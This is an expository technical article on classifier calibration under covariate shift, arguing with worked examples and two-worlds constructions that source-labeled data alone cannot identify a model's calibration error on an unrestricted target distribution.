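# Why calibration under unrestricted covariate shift cannot be identified without information about the target

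## Calibration, covariate shift and what it means to identify a quantity

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "diabetes" or "no diabetes" for a patient's record. Most classifiers also give a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer, which is an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, give the example of a model that puts the risk of diabetes at 70% for a certain kind of patient. If the model is calibrated, about 70 of every 100 such patients have the disease. A hospital may send a case to a doctor whenever the model's confidence is low, but this fails if the confidence is high on cases the model gets wrong.

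Developers check and correct a model's calibration on examples whose true classes they know. When the model is then used on inputs from a different distribution, those examples alone do not determine how often it will be right at a given confidence.

### Confidence, correctness and calibration

Write X for the input, Y for its true class and ŷ(x) for the class that the model predicts at input x. The model gives that prediction the confidence s(x). The correctness rate c(x) is the true probability that the prediction is right:

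c(x) = P(Y = ŷ(x) | X = x)

This rate can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because an input does not always determine its class. For example, one of two patients with identical readings may be ill and the other not. We do not observe c(x) directly, because each label only shows whether one prediction was right.

A model is calibrated when, at every confidence level v that it uses,

E[c(X) | s(X) = v] = v

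The left side is the average correctness rate over all inputs that receive confidence v, which is the fraction of those predictions we expect to be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Here are ten invented predictions, with their correctness rates filled in as if we knew them.

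| Input | Confidence s(x) | Correctness rate c(x) | Prediction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | yes |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | no |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | yes |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | yes |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | no |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | yes |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | no |

Four of the five predictions at confidence 0.8 are right, as are three of the five at 0.6. The correctness rates also average 0.8 and 0.6, so the model is calibrated on these inputs. Pointwise calibration would require s(x) = c(x) at every input, but only inputs 3 and 8 meet that condition. The errors at the other eight inputs cancel within each confidence level, but only for this mix of inputs.

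The condition above, top-label calibration, concerns only the predicted class. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, work mainly with canonical calibration, a stricter condition that requires the model's whole list of class probabilities to match the true frequencies. A model that satisfies the canonical condition also satisfies the top-label one.

### Measuring calibration error and correcting it

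The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the fraction right, taken over confidence levels. Because confidence varies continuously, a finite sample rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same value, so practitioners group them. The usual recipe divides the range from 0 to 1 into M equal intervals, or bins. For each bin B_m it compares the accuracy acc(B_m), which is the fraction of predictions in the bin that are right, with the average confidence conf(B_m), and then weights the gap by the bin's share of the n predictions:

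ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

ECE stands for expected calibration error. Every gap in the table is zero. If the model had given the first five inputs 0.9 instead of 0.8 and still been right on four of them, that bin would have a gap of 0.1 and a weight of one half, so the ECE would be 0.05. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, and for a calibrated model the plot follows the diagonal. The ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins, since an overconfident group and an underconfident group can cancel out within a wide bin. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training losses for calibration, mentions cumulative measures that need no bin width.

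Guo and colleagues measured this error on image and document classifiers and found it typically between 4% and 10%. The commonest remedy is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. Before a neural network produces probabilities it produces one raw score per class, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1(x), …, z_K(x) into probabilities, and temperature scaling first divides all of them by one positive number T, the temperature:

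s(x) = max_k exp(z_k(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x)/T)

With logits 4, 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.87 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2. It approaches 1/K as T grows and 1 as T approaches zero. Dividing the logits by a positive T never changes which one is largest, so the predictions and the accuracy don't change.

The developer chooses T by minimising the negative log-likelihood on labeled examples that the network did not train on. This is the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to the true class, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the fitted T usually exceeds 1, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes. Adjusting this one parameter often reduces calibration error substantially. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling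 cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. The fitted T depends only on the labeled source data, so it stays the same when the model is used on a different distribution, whether or not it suits the new inputs.

### Three kinds of shift

Let P_S be the source distribution, which the labeled data come from, and P_T the target distribution, to which we apply the model. Each is a joint distribution over inputs and labels, and the kinds of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution stays the same between source and target.

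Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, or covariates, changes, P_T(X) ≠ P_S(X), but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, P_T(Y | X) = P_S(Y | X). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. Covariate shift changes how often each input occurs but not the correctness rate c(x) at each input, because c(x) depends only on the model and P(Y | X).

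Under label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitals where a disease is more or less common but produces the same symptoms. This changes c(x). Suppose 10% of patients at the first hospital are ill, and a symptom appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Among patients with the symptom, 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, are ill, so a model that answers "healthy" with confidence 0.69 is calibrated on them. At a second hospital, half of the patients are ill, so 80% of those with the symptom are ill, and the same answer with confidence 0.69 is right only 20% of the time.

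Joint shift is any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, with nothing assumed to stay fixed. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that moves to a hospital with different monitoring equipment. The new equipment gives different readings for the same patient, so both the inputs and the relation between readings and illness change, and reweighting the old data to resemble the new does not fix the model. They consider joint shifts more common than not in healthcare. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) also reports the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too narrow for common adaptation tasks.

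Assuming covariate shift rather than joint shift can only make a quantity easier to identify. Joint shift allows every pair of source and target distributions that covariate shift allows, and many more, so a quantity that is not identified under covariate shift is not identified under joint shift either.

Definitions of covariate shift differ on whether they require overlap, which matters here. Overlap means that the target's support, the region where it puts probability, lies inside the source's. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) require it in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Dong and colleagues require only that the input distributions differ and the conditional stays the same. A shift between photographs and cartoons satisfies the second definition but, for practical purposes, not the first.

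### Identification and estimation

We may be unable to learn a quantity because we have too little data or because the data are of the wrong kind. Economists met the second problem early, when they tried to separate supply from demand using prices and quantities. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population that the data come from. If so, the quantity is identified, meaning that the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely.

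Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, turn this into a definition that applies well beyond the usual statistical models. Each world that the assumptions permit determines both what we would observe and the value of the quantity we want to know. The quantity is identified from a given body of observations if it has the same value in every permitted world that produces those observations. To prove that a quantity is not identified, we therefore need only two permitted worlds that produce the same observations but differ in the value of the quantity.

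The hospital example already contains such a pair. Suppose an analyst has unlimited labeled records from the first hospital, and unlimited records from the second but no diagnoses. Half of the second hospital's patients show the symptom. In one world the shift is a covariate shift, so 31% of patients with the symptom are ill, as before, and the answer "healthy" is right for 69% of them. In the other world it is a label shift, with half of all patients ill. The symptom then appears in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 of patients, which is also half, but "healthy" is right for only 20% of those who have it. The records available to the analyst have the same distribution in both worlds. Garg and colleagues construct a similar case with a mixture of two normal distributions, where any method that estimates a classifier's error correctly under one kind of shift gets it wrong under the other. Assuming covariate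 shift rules out the second world and gives the answer 69%, and no number of unlabeled records could replace that assumption.

Estimation error can be made as small as we like by collecting more data of the same kind. Five predictions at a true correctness rate of 0.8 give an observed fraction with a standard error of about 0.18, so the neat result in the table is partly luck. The standard error falls to 0.018 with 500 predictions and to under 0.002 with 50,000. But more records do not change the gap between 69% and 20%. As Lewbel points out, a quantity that is not identified cannot have a consistent estimator, meaning one that settles on the true value as the sample grows.

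Identification can fail to different degrees. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) defines the identified set as the set of values compatible with the data and the assumptions. A quantity is identified if this set contains one value and partially identified if it contains several, though the set may still be narrow enough to be useful. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, note that researchers often report this set as a lower and an upper bound.

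### What a practitioner may know, and the claim

Whether a quantity is identified depends on what one observes, and practitioners are not all in the same position.

| Data held | What an unlimited amount would reveal |
|---|---|
| Labeled source data only | P_S(X, Y) |
| Labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs | P_S(X, Y) and P_T(X) |
| Labeled data from several source domains | the joint distribution in each of those domains |
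| Labeled source data and some labeled target data | P_S(X, Y) and P_T(X, Y) |

The first row describes a developer who releases a model without knowing where people will use it. The second is the setting that Garg and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Pampari and Ermon all study, because inputs accumulate on their own once a model is in use, while labels take time and money to collect. Records from a dozen hospitals belong in the third row. They show how those hospitals differ from one another, but they are informative about a thirteenth only under some assumption that links it to the rest. In the last row, the target's own labels identify the quantity directly, so only estimation error remains.

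The claim examined here concerns the first row. Let g_T(v) = E_T[c(X) | s(X) = v] be the model's accuracy on the target at confidence v. The model is calibrated on the target exactly when g_T(v) = v at every confidence level that occurs there.

Suppose an analyst knows the model and the exact source distribution P_S(X, Y), and knows that the source and target share the same P(Y | X). If P_T(X) can be any distribution over inputs, this knowledge does not in general identify g_T or the calibration error on the target.

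"Unrestricted" means that the target can be any distribution over inputs, including one that puts probability outside the source's support. Assuming a stable P(Y | X) doesn't help there, because the source data determine that conditional distribution only at inputs the source contains. If no photograph resembles a particular cartoon, labeled photographs do not determine c(x) for that cartoon, since P(Y | X) could be different for the cartoon and still be the same for every photograph.

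Even inside the source's support, where P_S(X, Y) fixes c(x), the analyst does not know how the target mixes inputs that share a confidence level. In the table, g_T(0.8) is 1 for a target made up of inputs 1 and 2, and 0.6 for one made up of inputs 4 and 5. The words "in general" are needed because of one exception. If the source covers every possible input and the model's correctness rate is the same at all inputs of equal confidence, then g_T equals its source counterpart at every confidence level, whatever the target.

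## Inputs the source data never covers

Suppose users of the classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs begin to submit cartoons. Let N be the set of new inputs, which have probability zero under the source and positive probability under the target. The argument that source data cannot determine the model's calibration on such a target has four premises.

1. Labeled source data determine the correctness rate c(x) only where the source puts probability.
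2. Covariate shift gives the target the same label probabilities as the source. The source has none on N, so the assumption leaves c(x) free there.
3. An unrestricted target can put any share of its probability on N.
4. The model's accuracy at confidence v, g_T(v), is an average of c(x) over all target inputs with that confidence, including the new ones.

Source data and covariate shift together therefore do not identify g_T. Premises 3 and 4 only restate definitions, but premises 1 and 2 need an argument.

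### Why source labels leave c(x) open

To estimate c at a photograph x₀, a developer can average the model's successes over source inputs within a small distance of x₀, and shrink that distance as data accumulate. If c is continuous at x₀, the average converges to c(x₀). This procedure fails at a cartoon because no source input falls within a certain distance of it, so once the window is narrower than that, there is nothing to average. Manski (1992) explains this problem for extrapolation in general in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*. A better estimator would fail too, because the source data determine only the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and changing the label probabilities at the cartoon leaves that distribution unchanged. Continuity helps only if there is also a limit on how fast c can change.

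Held-out source data lie in the same region as the training data, so testing on them cannot show whether a model is calibrated outside that region. Dominitz and Manski (2024) criticise K-fold validation, in which a developer repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. They want evaluation to cover every population for which the model may have to make predictions, so that practitioners must consider that the future may not resemble the past.

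Premise 2 may look wrong, since covariate shift is an assumption about label probabilities at every input. But a conditional probability is a ratio. For an input x that occurs with positive probability,

P_S(Y = cat | X = x) = P_S(X = x, Y = cat) / P_S(X = x)

For a cartoon that the source never produces, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the ratio could be any number. More generally, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) states that the source determines a conditional probability only up to sets of inputs with source probability zero. If the target's support extends beyond the source's, the average of that conditional probability over the target is therefore arbitrary. When the event is "the prediction is right", the conditional probability is c(x) and its average over the target is the model's target accuracy.

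Covariate shift also has a stronger reading, in which a single mechanism labels all inputs, including cartoons, in both distributions. Under this reading, c(x) has a definite value at every cartoon, but we can't learn it from the source data because they contain no labeled cartoons. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) accordingly lists two separate conditions: the label probabilities agree at every input, and the source population covers the target's inputs. Garg and colleagues prove that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identified only if the assumptions, the source distribution and the target inputs together determine P_T(Y | X) uniquely. Without overlap, covariate shift does not meet this condition on N.

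### Two worlds with the same source data

The proof uses two worlds that produce the same source data but differ in calibration. Let the target put all its probability on N. In the always-right world, the true class of every x in N is the model's prediction ŷ(x), so c(x) = 1 on N. In the always-wrong world, the true class is some other class, so c(x) = 0 on N. The worlds are identical on the source's support, so they produce the same labeled data, however much is collected. Both satisfy covariate shift because an input's label does not depend on whether the input came from the source or the target.

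Now let the model, or any procedure that adjusts its confidence, give the new inputs whatever confidences s(x) it likes. Among target inputs at confidence v, all predictions are right in the always-right world and none are right in the always-wrong world. The gaps between accuracy and confidence satisfy

|1 − v| + |0 − v| ≥ 1

at every v. Averaging over confidence levels, we get

CE_right + CE_wrong ≥ 1

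where CE is the calibration error in each world. At least one of the two errors must be 1/2 or more.

Choosing the confidence at random does not help. A randomized procedure receives the same data in both worlds, so it has the same chance of producing any given set of confidences in both. The inequality holds for every such set, and therefore on average, so the expected calibration error is at least 1/2 in one of the worlds. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses a similar pair of worlds to show that no learner with only source data can guarantee a low error rate on the target.

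If only a share π of target inputs is new, the bound shrinks in proportion. Let π(v) be the fraction of target inputs at confidence v that are new. The model's accuracy at that level is π(v) higher in the world where it is always right on new inputs than in the world where it is always wrong on them, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy in the two worlds sum to at least π(v). Averaged over confidence levels, this sum is at least π, so at least one world has a calibration error of at least π/2.

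The model may get nearly all the cartoons right, but the photographs and their labels would be the same if it got every cartoon wrong.

### When 30% of the inputs are new

Suppose that 30% of target inputs are new, that the model is right on 90% of the rest, and that it gives every input a confidence of 0.9. Let a be its unknown accuracy on the new inputs. Its accuracy on the whole target is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × a = 0.63 + 0.3a

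Suppose a model has confidence 0.9 on every input, and 30% of target inputs come from a region the source data never covers. If the model is right on 90% of the other target inputs and on a fraction a of the new ones, its target accuracy is 0.63 + 0.3a. This can be anywhere from 0.63, if every new prediction is wrong, to 0.93, if every one is right. The model is calibrated on the target only if a = 0.9. Otherwise its calibration error is 0.3 × |0.9 − a|, which can reach 0.27 if the model is overconfident on the new inputs but only 0.03 if it is underconfident, because accuracy can exceed 0.9 by at most 0.1.

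The analyst needs target inputs to know that the share is 30%. With source data alone it could be anything.

| Share of target inputs that are new | Lowest target accuracy | Highest target accuracy | Largest calibration error at confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

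If the share of target inputs that the source never covers is unknown, accuracy on the target can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Even the 90% accuracy on inputs the source does cover is an assumption here, since the target may contain them in different proportions.

With 30% of the inputs new, the target accuracy is partially identified, and its identified set is the interval from 0.63 to 0.93. The economist Charles Manski began the systematic study of such sets in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), a survey of the field, opens with his example of a researcher who interviews a sample of homeless people and returns six months later to see who has a home. She can locate only some of them. The overall share with a home is the share among the people she locates times the fraction she locates, plus the unknown share among the others times the remaining fraction.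 Setting the unknown share to 0 and then to 1 gives the lowest and highest possible overall shares, called worst-case bounds. If she finds 70% of the sample and 90% of those have homes, the bounds are again 0.63 and 0.93.

The width of the interval equals the fraction of people the researcher cannot find, no matter how many she interviewed at the start. Molinari stresses that only a different and better type of data, such as a survey that loses fewer people, can reduce an identification problem. For the classifier, the better data would be labeled cartoons.

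*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) treats the target's labels as missing data. Covariate shift is then equivalent to the assumption that labels are missing at random, meaning that at any given input the missing labels have the same distribution as the observed ones. This assumption cannot be tested without some further condition. At an input the source data never covers, there are no observed labels to compare with the missing ones, and the paper also requires the target's support to lie inside the source's.

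An interval can be enough to act on. A hospital that would accept any accuracy above 60% can use the model in the 30% example, but one that requires 80% cannot tell whether the model qualifies. An analyst who reports 90% for the whole target has assumed that a = 0.9, and the source labels give no reason to prefer that value to another. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls extrapolation from untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation". He reports that many researchers stick to exact predictions even when the foundations are fragile, and suggests that professional rewards for strong findings encourage this.

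### Would a confidence of 50% be safe?

If source data cannot distinguish a world where the model is always right on new inputs from one where it is always wrong, a confidence of 0.5 on those inputs minimises the worst-case calibration error. When the whole target is new, the error is 1/2 in both worlds, and every other constant confidence does worse in one of them. An error of 1/2 is still large, though, and 0.5 is calibrated only if half of the predictions on new inputs are right. A ten-class model that guesses blindly on them, with all classes equally common, is right 10% of the time, so 0.5 overstates its accuracy by 0.4.

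In the 30% example, suppose the developer can recognise the new inputs and lowers the model's confidence on them to 0.5. The largest possible calibration error falls from 0.27 to 0.15, which is the lower bound π/2. But if the model is right on 90% of the new inputs, the change raises its calibration error from 0 to 0.12.

With two classes, a developer can make a confidence of 0.5 correct in every world by replacing the model's prediction on each new input with a fair coin toss. The toss matches the true class half the time whatever that class is, so its answers are calibrated, but they give no information about the class. The two-worlds bound does not rule this out because it applies to a model whose predictions stay fixed while its confidence varies.

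Prediction sets, lists of classes meant to include the true one with a stated probability, face a similar trade-off. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs two target distributions under joint shift with identical labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs. Under one, a certain class is common enough in part of the input space that a valid method has to list it there. The method cannot distinguish the two targets, so it also lists the class under the other, where it does not belong.

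### Larger models and Bayesian priors

The two-worlds bound holds for any confidence function s(x), so it applies to networks of any size. But larger models often have broader training data, and if that data includes labeled cartoons, cartoons are no longer new. Zhao considers this for foundation models, which developers train on a broad mixture of data and then adapt to many tasks. Broad training can make a target more familiar, but the mixture is usually opaque, and it is hard to say which targets it covers. A model may also look robust only because a benchmark resembles its training data.

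Zhao's example of a shortcut feature suggests how a failure like the one in the always-wrong world could arise naturally, although a rule that holds for every photograph and reverses for every cartoon may seem contrived. In an extreme version, every cat in the source photographs is indoors, every dog is outdoors, and the model has learned to answer from the background. It is right on every source photograph. Labeling by the animal and labeling by the background both fit the source data perfectly, but they give opposite labels to a cat in a garden, and the model is wrong there if the label follows the animal. We reject the background rule because we know what cats are, and that knowledge does not come from the labeled photographs.

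A general preference for simple rules does not remove the need for such knowledge. In 1992 Manski noted that when models agree on the support and differ off it, researchers can only judge their plausibility subjectively or collect data where the models disagree. Testing can detect a model's failure on the support but not off it. In his 2026 paper, Manski discusses Occam's razor and cites the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who holds it to be an a priori principle that simplicity is evidence for truth. Manski replies that he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Even if Swinburne is right, his principle is an additional assumption about N, and it hardly favors either rule in the example of the cats, since both are about equally simple.

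A Bayesian analyst would put a prior distribution on the unknown accuracy a and update it on the data. Let φ stand for everything that the source distribution determines. The probability of the source data depends on φ and not on a, so

p(a | data) = ∫ p(a | φ) p(φ | data) dφ

Source data update an analyst's beliefs about φ but not the conditional prior p(a | φ). Suppose, in the 30% example, that one analyst considers all values of a equally likely, another has a prior with mean 0.9, and both treat a as independent of φ. Their expected target accuracies remain 0.78 and 0.90 however much source data they collect. In the missing-data example of *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012), the identified set runs from φ₁φ₂ to φ₁φ₂ + 1 − φ₁, where φ₁ is the share of outcomes observed and φ₂ is the success rate among them. With φ₁ = 0.7 and φ₂ = 0.9,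 the set runs from 0.63 to 0.93, and the priors only determine how belief is distributed within it.

A prior can also link a to φ. An analyst who is certain that accuracy on new inputs lies within 10 percentage points of accuracy on familiar ones can narrow the target accuracy to between 0.87 and 0.93. Source data then inform a, but only through that link, which cannot be tested with those data. If many worlds were drawn from the analyst's prior, a confidence equal to the prior's mean would be right on average across them, but the developer has to deploy the model in just one.

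### Recognising an unusual input

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input comes from the source distribution. Simple detectors use the network's own output. One flags an input when its highest softmax probability is low. Another computes an energy score from the logits z_k(x),

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k(x)/T)

and flags the input when the score is above a threshold. Both scores depend only on the model and the input, so they take the same values in the always-right world and the always-wrong world. Even a perfect detector, which flags every cartoon and no photograph, therefore leaves the model's accuracy on cartoons undetermined.

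Such a detector would still be useful. It would measure the share of new inputs, which the bounds require. In the 30% example, the developer could keep the confidence of 0.9 on the familiar inputs, where it is calibrated, and treat accuracy as unknown only on the flagged ones, where it can be anything from 0 to 1. She could also send the flagged inputs to a person.

Real detectors are less reliable. Zhao explains that softmax probabilities are relative scores among the known classes and need not measure whether an input belongs to any of them, so one accidentally large logit is enough to produce high confidence. Logits of 8, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.997 whatever the picture shows. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, often improve calibration under moderate shift, but Zhao notes that they can still make errors with high confidence when the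 meaning of the inputs changes severely. A developer has to label some of the inputs a detector flags to find out whether the model errs more often on them, and needs a further assumption to apply the result to another kind of unusual input.

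## Inputs the source data does cover

Calibration can also fail when the source distribution covers every target input. Suppose from here on that covariate shift holds exactly, and that any set of inputs with probability zero under the source also has probability zero under the target. Then the density ratio w(x) exists everywhere. It measures how much more likely input x is under the target than under the source.

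Suppose the cat and dog classifier gives every photograph a confidence of 0.8. It is right on all daylight photographs (group A) and on 60% of night photographs (group B). Half of the source photographs come from each group, so the classifier is right on 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 of them and is perfectly calibrated on the source. If a share q of the target comes from group A, its accuracy on the target is 0.6 + 0.4q.

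| Share of group A in the target | Accuracy at confidence 0.8 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The probability of each label given the photograph is the same in every row, and both groups are common in the source. Accuracy on held-out source data would still be 0.8, and the reliability curve would lie on the diagonal. The developer would notice the difference between the groups only if she separated the photographs by lighting.

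Adjusting the confidence afterwards does not help if the new value depends only on the old one, because both groups then receive the same new value. Temperature scaling with two classes works this way. A new value of 0.64 would be correct for the target with 10% daylight photographs, but 0.32 too low for the target with 90%.

### Shifts that do no harm

Some changes in the mix leave calibration intact. Dong and colleagues give the exact condition. The model's accuracy at confidence v is the same in both domains if and only if

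E_S[c(X) | s(X) = v] = E_T[c(X) | s(X) = v]

A model calibrated on the source is therefore calibrated on the target exactly when this equation holds at every confidence level that occurs in the target data. The paper states the theorem for the whole list of class probabilities and adds the version shown here, which covers the predicted class.

Accuracy at confidence v is the average of c(x) over the inputs that receive v. Since c is the same function in both domains, the accuracies agree exactly when these averages do. This condition nearly restates the definition of accuracy at a confidence level, but it is useful because it is much weaker than equality of the input distributions, which many methods for calibration under covariate shift try to achieve by reweighting.

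For example, in the table of ten predictions at the start, a target with equal shares of inputs 1, 4, 7 and 9 satisfies the condition. Inputs 1 and 4 have correctness rates of 1.0 and 0.6, which average 0.8, and inputs 7 and 9 have rates of 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6. The model stays calibrated even though six of the ten inputs are absent from the target.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the condition with a single numerical input X, which is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean −0.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The model gives class 1 the probability 1 − 0.25X², while the true probability is 1 − 0.5|X|. (Both formulas give valid probabilities only for X between −2 and 2, so the two distributions need to be cut off there.) The model predicts 0.75 at both X = −1 and X = 1. Of the inputs with this prediction, 73% are at −1 in the source and 73% are at 1 in the target.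 The true probability is 0.5 at both points, so class 1 has a frequency of 0.5 among these inputs in both distributions.

This shift doesn't increase the calibration error, but the model is wrong by 0.25 at this level in both domains. The example depends on symmetry. If the true probability were 0.8 at −1 and 0.6 at 1, class 1 would occur 75% of the time at this level in the source and 65% of the time in the target. The same model would then look almost perfectly calibrated on source data but be overconfident by 0.10 on target data.

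If a model is not calibrated on the source, the condition preserves its accuracy at each confidence level but not its overall calibration error, which also depends on how often each level occurs. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time at confidence 0.8 and 50% of the time at confidence 0.6. If these accuracies stay the same but the share of predictions at 0.6 rises from 10% to 50%, the calibration error rises from 0.01 to 0.05.

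A developer who has only source data cannot check the condition, because its right side is an average over target inputs. Dong and colleagues turn it into a training loss that uses unlabeled target inputs. They also calibrated each model on its source domains and measured its calibration error on a new one. The error rose from 1.54% to 16.2% when a digit classifier moved from two collections of digit images to a third, and from 1.47% to 55.8% when a classifier of ordinary images moved to sketches. These results do not establish that a changed mix of familiar inputs caused the increases. Sketches overlap little with photographs, so much of the second increase may come from inputs that the source does not cover.

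### Calibration under every mix

A developer who does not know the target's mix of inputs may want a model that is calibrated on any target within the source's support. A model meets this requirement if and only if it is pointwise calibrated, meaning that s(x) = c(x) except on a set of inputs with source probability zero.

One direction is immediate. If s(x) = c(x) except on a set with source probability zero, that set also has target probability zero. So c(x) = v for almost all target inputs with confidence v, and their average correctness rate is v however the target distribution weights them.

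For the converse, suppose that s and c differ on a set with positive source probability. Then the model is overconfident on a set of positive probability, or underconfident on one. Take the overconfident case, and let D be the set of inputs where s(x) > c(x). Let the target be the source restricted to D, so that w(x) = 1/P_S(D) on D and 0 elsewhere. Every target input now has a confidence above its correctness rate. No underconfident input remains to cancel the difference, and therefore

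CE_T = E_S[s(X) − c(X) | X ∈ D] > 0

Reversing the signs in the same construction gives the underconfident case. In the table of ten predictions, D consists of inputs 4, 5, 9 and 10, which have gaps of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The model is calibrated on all ten inputs together, but its calibration error on these four is 0.2.

Calibration can fail even if the target includes some inputs on which the model is underconfident, as most real targets might. Suppose a share 1 − λ of the target follows the source and the remaining λ comes from D. If the model is calibrated on the source, its average confidence there equals its average accuracy. On the target, its average confidence exceeds its average accuracy by λ · E_S[s(X) − c(X) | X ∈ D], whereas a calibrated model would have no such gap. The model is therefore miscalibrated for every λ above zero, although the error may be small. With λ = 0.1,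 the ten predictions have an error of at least 0.02.

Pointwise calibration is one end of a range. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, characterise every perfectly calibrated function. In the notation used here, s is calibrated on the source if and only if there is some function g for which

s(x) = E_S[c(X) | g(X) = g(x)]

A calibrated model divides the inputs into cells and gives each input the average correctness rate of its cell. If the whole input space is one cell, the model's confidence is always its overall accuracy on the source. If each input is its own cell, the confidence is c(x), the correctness rate at x. Both models are calibrated on the source, but only the second stays calibrated however the target weights the inputs.

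Calibration error on source data therefore cannot distinguish the safest confidence function from the most fragile. It is zero whether the cat and dog model always gives a confidence of 0.8 or gives 1.0 by day and 0.6 at night. Other measures, such as the Brier score, do distinguish them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one). It is 0.16 for the constant confidence and 0.12 for the one that depends on lighting.

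*Beyond calibration* (2022) suggests that groups like A and B are not rare in real networks, so the problem may matter in practice.

The grouping loss measures how far a model's confidences remain from the true probabilities even after calibration. In vision and language networks, recalibration often left large differences in error among inputs of equal confidence. For ConvNeXt, an image classifier, the grouping loss exceeded the calibration loss. Because the true probabilities are unknown, a lower bound on the grouping loss was estimated by splitting the inputs at each confidence level with a decision tree. This estimate can miss differences that the tree does not separate.

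### What unlimited source data would settle

Unlimited labeled source data identify c(x) at almost every input the target can contain. A developer could therefore keep the model's predictions and replace each confidence with c(x). The resulting model would be calibrated on every target within the source support, and the developer would not need to see any target inputs.

How well the original model is calibrated in use depends on the target's mix of inputs. For the cat and dog model, the calibration error can be anything from 0 to 0.2. In general, the target accuracy at confidence v can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest correctness rates among source inputs at that confidence. Source labels determine these two endpoints but not where the target accuracy falls between them.

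So a model's calibration error is not identified even where c(x) is identified. The developer can repair the model there without knowing the error, but she can't do this for cartoons.

### What finite source data can settle

The repair requires an estimate of c(x) at each input, but in finite data most inputs occur at most once. The developer therefore has to use data from similar inputs, which is sound only if c changes slowly between them.

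Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asks what remains possible without such assumptions. The aim is to give an interval for the probability of a binary label at a new input. If the label is "the prediction is right", that probability is c(x). The intervals must contain the true probability at least, say, 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of inputs and labels. This requirement is lenient because the 90% is an average over new inputs, so the intervals may fail at particular ones.

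Barber proves that if no single input has positive probability, as with continuous measurements, any such interval must also contain the label itself at least 90% of the time. The label is always 0 or 1, so the interval has to reach one end of the scale, and often both. The average length of the intervals therefore has a lower bound that does not depend on the number of examples. If the correctness rate is the same at every input, Barber's formula gives these values for 90% intervals:

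| Correctness rate at every input | Smallest possible average length |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |

At a rate of 0.5, the developer could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 90% of the time and an empty interval otherwise. At a rate of 0.99, the intervals can be short because the probability is close to the label. Barber also constructs intervals whose length approaches the bound whenever the label probability can be estimated consistently, so no other method can improve on them much.

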